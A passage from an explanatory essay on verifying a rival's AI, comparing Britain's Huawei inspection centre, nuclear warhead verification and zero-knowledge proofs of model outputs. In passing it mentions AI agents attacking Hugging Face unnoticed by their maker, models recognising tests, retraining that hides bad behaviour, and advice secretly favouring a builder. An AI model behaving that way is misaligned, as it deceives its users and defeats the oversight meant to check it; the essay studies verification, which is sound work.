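Hugging Face didn't have to rely on Z.ai because it had the model's weights, but the builder of a superintelligence might never release its weights. The leading American companies already withhold theirs, and China may become less open too. On 8 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed new limits with several companies, including Z.ai.

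The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* attributes China's current openness to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. If this shortage is the main cause, a Chinese laboratory that took the lead by building a superintelligence would have less reason to publish it.

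If the builder did release the weights, a state relying on the system could, with enough computing power, keep its data at home and stop the builder from switching off its copy. It could also use the superintelligence only for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, finding the factors of a very large number can be very hard, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. This would be a safer way to use a rival's system, and some of the answers could be very valuable.

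But a state would also want advice that it could not check in this way. If a superintelligence recommended an economic policy, the effects might take years to appear and could have many other causes. Hugging Face's engineers could have done GLM-5.2's work themselves, only more slowly, but officials could not reproduce the reasoning of a system far more capable than they are. By the time they noticed that its advice favoured its builder, they might already have acted on it. The loss from a compromised system would then be much closer to the 100 in the earlier example than to 1, and the state would tolerate less than a 2% chance of compromise.

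Holding the weights and the machines also does not guarantee control. OpenAI had both when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but according to Reuters, cited by Forlini, it did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A state hosting a rival's superintelligence would have to control a more capable system while knowing less than its builder about how it came to behave as it does.

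## Britain's centre for inspecting Huawei equipment

British telephone companies have depended on Huawei equipment every day since the mid-2000s, whereas Hugging Face used a Chinese model for a single investigation. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is one of the world's largest makers of network equipment. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearance searched its products for weaknesses. Seven annual reports, published from 2015 to 2021, describe how Britain inspected a rival state's complex technology while relying on it.

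### An inspection centre that Huawei owned

Because Huawei owned and funded the centre, the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies questioned in 2013 whether HCSEC could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. The committee recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, or at least that the government supervise them more closely. After a review, the government kept the staff employed by Huawei, mainly so that they would have full access to its equipment, code and design teams.

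In 2014 the government tightened its control further by setting up an oversight board, chaired by GCHQ's head of cyber security with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) required the board to work by consensus but gave GCHQ the final decision in a dispute. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior staff, and the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year. Employees needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. In 2017 three recruits who had started work under supervision failed the vetting and had to leave.

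Huawei also had a say in choosing the centre's new director. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ agreed to it. Two GCHQ officials and Huawei's global cyber security officer then interviewed the candidates and picked a man from Microsoft, and Huawei ratified his appointment in Shenzhen.

The centre's engineers could read Huawei's source code, take its equipment apart and build copies of British operators' networks to attack. When the centre moved to a larger building in 2018, British officials had to approve it as secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters had to approve it as secure enough to hold all of the company's source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

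Huawei took a considerable risk by agreeing to the inspections. The centre normally reported a new flaw simultaneously to Huawei, the affected operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. In rare cases it withheld the full details from Huawei until British operators had protected their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) disclosed that this happened in 2019. During such a delay, a foreign intelligence agency knew more than Huawei about a flaw in Huawei's product. The company presumably accepted this because it wanted to keep its British customers.

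### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The board's early conclusions were favourable. In 2016 it told the government's National Security Adviser that the centre had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion the next year, according to the official page for its third report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

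In July 2018 the board said it could offer "only limited assurance", for two reasons. Inspectors could not show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Many Huawei products also used an old operating system from an outside supplier, whose standard support would end in 2020, while some of the products were due to stay in use for longer. All the programs on this system shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could let an attacker take over the rest.

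The board was harsher in 2019, when it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress since the previous year. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its methods, but the board called this only an initial budget for unspecified activities. The board had asked for a concrete plan to repair a single product, the software of a 4G base station. The NCSC and the operators rejected Huawei's plan, and a second plan four weeks later was no better.

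The 2020 report again gave limited assurance. The centre had found significantly more vulnerabilities than the year before, which the NCSC attributed to better inspection and some particularly badly written components rather than to a general decline in quality. If inspection had improved, the centre had probably missed some of these flaws in earlier years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but that the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

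The board agreed on these reports unanimously, so Huawei's representative accepted the finding of serious and systematic defects. The auditors found no major problem with the centre's independence. Both Huawei and the British government could accept HCSEC as a checker, and in this respect it did better than anything the United States and China now have for AI.

### Matching the code to the network

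Programmers write source code, which engineers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that a machine runs, which people can read only with great difficulty. Inspectors learn little about a telephone network by approving source code unless that code produced the binary the network runs. They can check this by compiling the source code again and comparing the result with the manufacturer's released product. The two need not be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. The board called this "binary equivalence".

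HCSEC first tried it in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the code, and the board thought Huawei had done so since 2017. So when the board judged the risks "sufficiently mitigated" in 2016, its inspectors had been working from incomplete code. The 2017 report discussed the missing code and still reached the same conclusion.

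Huawei itself could not reliably produce the same binary twice, so having all the code did not solve the problem. The machines it used for compiling contained leftovers from earlier work. Some of its compilers could turn the same source code into different binaries, and components with the same version number contained different code. The NCSC and HCSEC asked Huawei to analyse four products. After a great deal of work, Huawei and HCSEC got repeatable results for one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the other software in their networks.

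By the end of 2019, eight years after its first attempt, HCSEC had matched eight product builds. Huawei committed to making matching possible from December 2020 for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain and had not changed how it normally built software.

The centre also had to inspect the same product several times. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of one 5G base station. Huawei said all five came from a single global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not rely on inspections done in other countries.

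A perfect match shows that the inspectors have read the right code but, as the board pointed out, it does not show whether the software is safe.

### What the inspectors found

HCSEC evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Some were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption. The board gave more detailed figures for the 4G base station because HCSEC had compared two versions of its software to see whether Huawei's improvements were working.

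One test concerned OpenSSL, a free library of code that many products use to encrypt data. A product should have only one copy, kept up to date, so that a single repair fixes every program that uses it. The older version of the base station software contained 70 complete copies and 304 partial ones. Huawei had cut these to six complete copies and 17 partial ones in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain ten OpenSSL flaws that were already public, some since 2006.

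HCSEC also counted how often the software used unsafe functions to move data around in memory. A safe function checks that the data will fit into the space set aside for it. An unsafe one does not, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use the safe functions. The inspectors counted both kinds on a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network:

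| Task | Uses of safe functions | Uses of unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | 22% |
| Assembling formatted text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | 9% |

In some places Huawei's programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. An engineer reading the main code would have seen only the safe name. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The developers may only have wanted to satisfy an internal rule with as little work as possible, but someone planting a weakness for a spy agency could have used the same method.

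### The ban of July 2020

The British government knew about these defects when it decided, on 28 January 2020, to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts, capped its share of the rest at 35%, and made HCSEC's continued work one of the conditions. On 14 July, it reversed the decision. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

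The main change in between was in American law. In May 2019 the US government had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to a listed firm without a licence. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. HCSEC had already begun examining some redesigned products in late 2019, and found it would need more staff time and hardware expertise to be as confident about them as it had been about the old ones. The NCSC now feared that it and HCSEC could no longer give sufficient assurance about some products, and advised operators to stop buying them. The oversight board had no part in the decision.

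The sanctions also made it harder for HCSEC to buy some of its testing tools, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List too. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company, which the HCSEC Oversight Board called the only way to keep it going. The sanctions probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old operating system. At the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards, and a year later a quarter still needed to be updated or replaced.

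In October 2022 the government turned the ban into legally binding directions to operators. These required operators to remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2023, and kept the end of 2027 as the deadline for removing it from 5G altogether. In the meantime, the government allowed Huawei equipment to stay in use only under an inspection plan approved by the NCSC, so HCSEC still had work to do.

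Washington had pressed Britain for years to exclude Huawei, so ministers may have welcomed a technical reason to do so. The reason was real, but the sanctions had created it. Inspection did not cause the ban, since the inspectors' findings had been just as bad in January, when the government let Huawei in. But two years of "limited assurance" gave ministers little reason to resist the ban.

### Managed risk or hidden sabotage

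The NCSC argued in 2019 and 2020 that finding so many defects was a sign of the system "working properly", and that inspection remained the best way to manage the risk from Huawei. Thanks to HCSEC, Britain understood the weaknesses of the equipment it already had, and in one case in 2019 the NCSC used this knowledge to direct Huawei's repairs. Operators also designed their networks so that outsiders could reach little of the equipment, which made the flaws harder to exploit. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited them in Britain.

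Like Hugging Face's precautions with GLM-5.2, these measures did more to limit the damage a compromised product could do than to reduce suspicion that the product was compromised.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found, as Caixin Global reported in *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019). Huawei (2019) went further and claimed that the board's report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The NCSC's view covered only the defects it knew of. It could not have ruled out backdoors in general, because it could not then confirm that the code it had read was the code in the network.

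The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) drew nearly the opposite lesson. It argued that the findings gave detailed technical support to American concerns about Huawei, even if the Chinese state had nothing to do with the defects. An attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. Chinese law obliges Huawei to assist intelligence work, and if the company told a Chinese agency about a flaw before anyone repaired it, the agency would not need to plant one.

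Some of the evidence suggests carelessness. Any criminal or rival agency could have exploited the OpenSSL flaws that had been public since 2006, whereas a spy would prefer a way in that nobody else could use. But a deliberate flaw would be easy to hide among several hundred accidental ones. If a state thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is helping spies, and a merely careless company would be just as likely to produce the same flaws, then finding them should leave the state's estimate at 50%. HCSEC showed convincingly that Huawei's engineering was poor, but it had no comparable way to test the company's loyalty.

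Good engineering would have made that question easier to investigate. An unexplained function stands out in a well-organised product, and the developer can trace who wrote it and why. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace code to the people who wrote it, but in 2019 it had little confidence that Huawei knew what each version of its software contained. A state that relies on an AI therefore has reason to demand orderly records from the builder, even if it does not suspect the builder of anything.

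### Source code and trained models

An equivalent centre for an American superintelligence might be a building in Beijing that the American company owned and paid for. People with Chinese security clearance would work there, an official from a Chinese intelligence agency would chair the oversight board, and the company would keep a complete copy of its model there. Washington would almost certainly forbid this. A rival who stole the model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, whereas a competitor helped by stolen Huawei source code would still have needed factories to make the equipment.

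If the two governments did agree to it, the inspectors would find one of HCSEC's problems much easier: checking that the code they had examined was the code in use. A machine runs a model's weights without first translating them into another form. Inspectors who had examined one set of weights could therefore compare its hash with that of the set in use, provided they trusted the machine that reported the hash of the set in use. They would still have to match source code to binaries for the ordinary software around the model, such as the programs that filter its answers.

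Tracing the weights back to the training that produced them would be harder. Huawei could have made its compiling repeatable by following normal industry practice, as it did for a few products. AI developers have no similar fix available, because training runs do not repeat exactly.

Inspectors would also struggle to understand an AI model. HCSEC could count unsafe functions because engineers know which functions are dangerous and can find every place where a program uses them. Nobody has a list of dangerous patterns in a model's weights. Researchers can recognise only some of what goes on inside a model, which helps explain the mixed results of the audits described earlier.

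Repairs to an AI model would also be less certain. When HCSEC found badly written code that handled customers' traffic, the NCSC told Huawei to rewrite it, and the inspectors then read the new version. The usual repair for a model is further training, which may only hide the bad behaviour, and inspectors could not tell by reading the new weights whether the behaviour was gone.

HCSEC's engineers also understood Huawei's products very well, an advantage that inspectors of a superintelligence would not have. With fewer than 40 staff, the centre traced faults to causes that Huawei itself had not identified. It aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, a period in which AI companies now release several generations of models.

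Huawei also had a commercial reason to accept inspection, because British operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead. Even so, Huawei took six years to promise the inspectors all of its code. The builder of the only superintelligence would have no competitor, and a state relying on it would have much less bargaining power.

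## Nuclear warhead inspection and proofs that keep secrets

Huawei let British engineers read its source code and take its equipment apart. No nuclear power would give a rival's inspectors that kind of access to a warhead, so arms-control scientists have spent three decades looking for ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. Their methods are the closest precedent for examining an AI whose builder will not hand over the weights.

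American and Russian treaties have mostly avoided the problem by limiting deployed weapons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that deployed warheads are associated with missile silos, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can easily count. A treaty on dismantling stored warheads would be harder to verify, because a state could offer a decoy and keep the real weapon. Radiation measurements could expose a decoy, but detailed ones would also reveal the design of a genuine warhead. The nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so they cannot legally share designs with international inspectors even if they want to.

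### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, began working on the problem together. The two governments were considering putting plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring. Converting the plutonium into a form that revealed no secrets could take decades, so they wanted a way to start monitoring it before the conversion was finished.

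Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered four levels of ambition. The lowest covered only unclassified material. The second also covered classified pieces but did not try to establish that they came from warheads. The third would have confirmed that each item was a warhead or a particular component, and the fourth would have followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose the second level as difficult but achievable. An inspector could have confirmed that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but would have had to take the owner's word that the plutonium came from a warhead.

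The scientists first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely without learning any secrets, and found none. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, says that every method could expose a design if inspectors saw the raw data. The parties therefore agreed on a few yes-or-no questions about each item, which they called attributes. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three:

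- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Does it hold less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons plutonium does?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

Standard gamma-ray and neutron detectors could answer these questions, but their readings would be secret. The designers therefore put the instruments behind an information barrier, a set of shields and procedures that let the inspector see only the answers. The computers had no hard drives and stored the secret readings in memory that was erased when the power went off. A separate device would cut the power if anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement.

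The inspector also needed evidence that the machine was measuring anything at all, so the design included an open mode in which the inspector could see every reading from unclassified samples. The measuring equipment received no signal telling it which mode was on, so it could not use one to give correct readings only during tests. A rigged plutonium detector could perhaps still have told the unclassified samples from the secret items by their radiation, since the two might be quite different. The builder of an AI cannot easily offer even this limited assurance, because current models can often recognise a test.

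American scientists built two prototype inspection machines and found that secrecy made them hard to repair. Some faults appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic readings. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host, through a one-way link that would keep the host from tampering with the machine.

The parties also needed to decide how many containers to check. They assumed that losing about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If 1% of the containers in a large store were fakes, a sample of about 300 would probably include at least one, as in the earlier example of Hugging Face's log.

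The project ended for political reasons. By November 2001 the two governments were close to a model agreement, but Shea writes that the new Bush and Putin administrations supported the work less than their predecessors had. A separate plutonium agreement had already drawn attention away from it. In 2002 the two governments declared the project a success and left each state to negotiate its own arrangements with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna.

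The working group said in its final report that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems too generous, because Shea had written the year before that authenticating the instruments was still the IAEA's most challenging task, and at the seminar in 2014 he described it as unresolved. Scientists demonstrated a later prototype in 2009, but inspectors had no agreement under which they could use it. The two rivals had at least found a checker that both could accept, and Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that states could still base an agreement on the old draft.

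### A device that might spy or lie

Authentication was difficult because the host, which owned the warhead, feared that the measuring device would leak its secrets, while the inspector feared that the host had rigged the device to approve anything. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host country would have manufactured the instruments and its own security officials would have approved them. This would have eased the host's fear but increased the inspector's.

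MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, say that either fear is fairly easy to address alone, but addressing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. In their solution, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the two sides design the device together and several identical copies are made. The host checks all the copies. The inspector then randomly picks one for the inspection and another to take home and test as thoroughly as they like. The copy used to measure the warhead stays with the host because it may contain secrets.

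Suppose there are ten copies of the device and the inspector dismantles one. The host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles an honest one. If the inspector dismantles two, the host's best chance falls to 17.5%. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector is certain to dismantle a rigged copy, but the inspector's laboratory must still be able to recognise the tampering. This is why MacArthur and colleagues want the device to be simple, do as little as possible and contain only parts that both sides understand. They also assume that both governments want the agreement to work, and they warn that random selection can become expensive and cumbersome.

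Britain and Norway have tried joint design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes their battery-powered information barrier, which is built from commercial parts and checks only whether plutonium is weapons-grade. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and later improved its accuracy. They also wrote the software in both an ordinary programming language and a form much closer to machine instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate. The device was still a research tool after eight years of work by two friendly countries.

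A 2010 exercise went less well. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, where security rules prevented their hosts from giving them building plans or explaining how the containers were made. The inspectors left unsure how the activities they had heard about fitted together and whether the hosts could fake a measurement.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about another state's motives, from confidence, which rests on evidence. They conclude that a system for verifying dismantlement must produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other.

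### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Even a trustworthy device would miss some cheating if it measured only attributes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have agreed on thresholds, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will escape detection. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium just above the minimum mass would pass all three tests of the Trilateral Initiative.

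A stricter method compares each item with a reference warhead, or template. Inspectors would choose the reference at random from a site where weapons are deployed, since a state has good reason to keep real warheads there. But a detailed comparison would normally require highly secret measurements. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston present a solution based on the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure from cryptography that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

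A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on what they pass through, so the counts together would form a picture of the warhead's interior. To avoid recording that picture, the host secretly preloads each detector with the number of counts needed to reach an agreed total. The detectors contain a liquid in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and they have no electronics that someone could rig to leak secrets or falsify the results.

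Here is how this would work with three detectors and an agreed total of 100:

| Detector | Preloaded by host | Added by genuine warhead | Final count | Added by fake | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 100 | 85 | 130 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

With the genuine warhead, every detector reads 100, as the inspector knew it would, so the result reveals nothing about the design. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector B.

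The host might try to hide this by preloading detector B with 15 instead of 45. To prevent that, the host must supply two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the reference and which on the item under test. If the host has altered both sets, detector B will read 70 behind the reference. If it has altered only one, it has a 50% chance of escaping detection, because the inspector must use that set on the fake. The chance of escaping detection in five rounds is 1 in 32, about 3%. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) described this as 95% confidence after five rounds.

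Real counts also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the average, so a total of 100 would vary by about 10. The preloads must vary in the same random way, or the size of the variation would reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 70 bubbles in detector A every time, the final count would vary by only about 5.5, the square root of 30. An inspector who repeated the measurement could then work out that the warhead contributed 30.

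A larger total makes small differences easier to detect. Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection with a total of 1,000, in which a cheat had replaced a test object's tungsten rings with lead ones. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best method missed the substitution less than 1% of the time and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items, which the inspector would then retest. The host's secrets are safe only if the items match, so a state that presents a fake risks revealing something about the fake.

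### From simulation to experiment

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, showed that the comparison works with physical objects, as Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reported. They arranged aluminium and steel cubes to stand in for warheads. The preloaded detectors gave the expected total for the correct arrangement and clearly different counts for substantially altered ones.

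The experiment did not show how to use the method on real weapons. Space War's *Cryptographic technique that may have applicability to future nuclear disarmament agreements* mentions two open questions: how to store the preloaded detectors so that both sides remain satisfied with them, and how to irradiate real warheads safely.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories raised a more basic objection in R&D World, that the inspector gives up control of so much of the measurement that its authenticity becomes hard to trust. Peter Marleau and his colleagues proposed a form of imaging that would let the inspector control the detector throughout. A patterned mask rotates around the detector, with the two objects being compared on opposite sides. When the mask uncovers part of one object, it covers the matching part of the other, so the detector's count stays steady if the objects are identical.

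ZME Science describes another approach, in which the host makes a filter that is the physical complement of the warhead. A beam passes through both, and a genuine warhead produces a blank image. Because the host again supplies an essential part, the inspector would also need to test the filter on a trusted reference warhead.

### Proving what a model answered

AI models are easier to compare than warheads, because copies of the same weights are identical and have the same hash. It is harder to show that a secret set of weights produced a particular answer, but cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs for this too.

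The builder first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The examiner sends a question, and the builder returns the model's answer with a proof. To make the proof, software turns the billions of multiplications and additions behind the answer into equations that hold only if every step was correct. The examiner checks a short mathematical summary of these equations, which takes far less work than repeating the computation. The builder can also prove a test score without revealing the individual answers by including the marking in the computation.

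Proofs of this kind still take a long time to make. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, which could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Polyhedra reported that its software, zkPyTorch, needed about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours to prove, and a test with 1,000 such answers would take almost a year on one machine. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 93 times as many weights as that Llama model, although models of its type use only some of their weights for each token.

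The examiner could save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The builder would commit to all 1,000 answers, and the examiner would then choose 50 at random. Proving those 50 would take about 17 days on one machine. If another model had written 100 of the 1,000 answers, the examiner would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. But if the builder had replaced a single important answer, the examiner would have a 95% chance of missing it.

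These proofs usually work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions. The proof may therefore cover a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless the builder agrees to serve the version that the proof covers.

### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

A less computationally demanding option is to run an agreed test under confidential computing, the chip feature mentioned earlier. The builder supplies encrypted weights, the examiner supplies encrypted questions, and the chip releases only the score and a signed statement of which code and weights it used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing the weights used in the test with those used in training or in service, to confirm that the builder submitted the right model.

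In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, the company Phala found that running on sealed hardware slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and hardly slowed a model with 70 billion weights. Sealed hardware can therefore already handle much larger models than the published zero-knowledge systems can.

The signed statement can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract these keys from recent Intel server processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the builder of a shared system would normally have. The result supports Harack's warning against relying on confidential computing between great powers. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspection can often compensate for weak technology.

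Testing an AI system raises two problems similar to those of inspecting a warhead. The builder fears that the test code will leak the model's weights, and the examiner fears that the hardware will sign a false result. The examiner could reduce the second risk by randomly choosing one server for the test and another to take home and inspect. But an AI chip is much harder to check than the plutonium detector, whose designers removed every unnecessary function so that both sides could understand what remained. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a laboratory that dismantled one could easily overlook a small alteration.

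Joint research might still produce simpler hardware. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. They also warn that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built equipment, so both sides would still need to examine randomly chosen copies.

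### A proven score on an inadequate test

Even a perfect proof would show only which model took a test and what it scored. How much this helps depends on the test, as the earlier worked example shows. A state whose suspicion started at 50% would rely on the AI only if that fell below 14.3%. It might also think there is a one in ten chance that a builder with something to hide would submit a clean model for testing.

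| Share of compromised systems the test catches | Suspicion after a clean result, without proof | Suspicion after a clean result, with proof | Decision with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31.5% | 28.6% | refuses |
| 90% | 16.0% | 9.1% | relies |

Proving the model's identity changes the decision with the stronger test but makes almost no difference with the weaker one. Auditors never found the political loyalty without knowing whom it served, so even proof that the model passed would not change the state's suspicion that it has such a loyalty.

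The Trilateral Initiative accepted a similar gap when it chose to verify plutonium without verifying warheads. That was a sensible compromise, because weapons plutonium is dangerous whether or not it was ever in a warhead, so monitoring it permanently is useful in itself. But a good score on a loyalty test is useless to the relying state if the test cannot detect disloyalty, however securely the builder has proved the score.

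Examiners could use the AI they tested as a template and compare it with the one in service to find out whether the builder had changed it. But to check the AI's loyalty this way, they would need a template that both governments already knew to be impartial. Nuclear inspectors can look for a genuine warhead on a deployed missile, but examiners have no comparable place to look for an impartial superintelligence.

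## Nvidia's chips in China and verification by hardware

A chip can sign a statement about which model it is running, but the statement gives little assurance to anyone who distrusts the chip's maker. In 2025 Beijing showed that it distrusted Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for advanced AI chips.

Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to control a chip or read its data. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025, then lifted the block about two weeks before the summons.

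China's cyberspace regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and switching them off remotely, and noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. Neither claim showed that the H20 contained either feature. The regulator told Nvidia to submit evidence, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

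Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that they should never have them, because a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system.

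Nvidia had no easy way to prove its denial. It could have handed over the H20's complete design, but Chinese engineers would have had to confirm that the design matched the chips they had bought, just as the inspectors in Banbury had to match Huawei's source code to its products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this task, comparing a chip's design with a scan of its circuits, among the unsolved research problems.

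Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so the notices are not evidence that its experts had found anything wrong with the chip.

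### Tracking for the American government

The regulator was worried about the Chip Security Act, a tracking bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed three ways to establish a chip's location: inspections of the building, statements by the company, or signals from the chip.

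The timing of signals can show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This is precise enough to tell Texas from Shanghai, provided the signing key is still inside the right chip.

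In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator had reason to think that Nvidia could track its chips, but no reason from this to think that it had built tracking into the H20.

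Nvidia's software for locating chips was optional for customers when the company described it in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia would use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency. Nvidia also plans to inspect the chips in person after delivery.

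Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's servers that collects basic information about the machines and sends it to a cloud service managed by Nvidia, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It does not add a satellite locator or a remote off switch to the chip. When Nvidia earlier defended itself against the charge of back doors, it distinguished hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user", but the software is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds.

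### The export rule of November 2026

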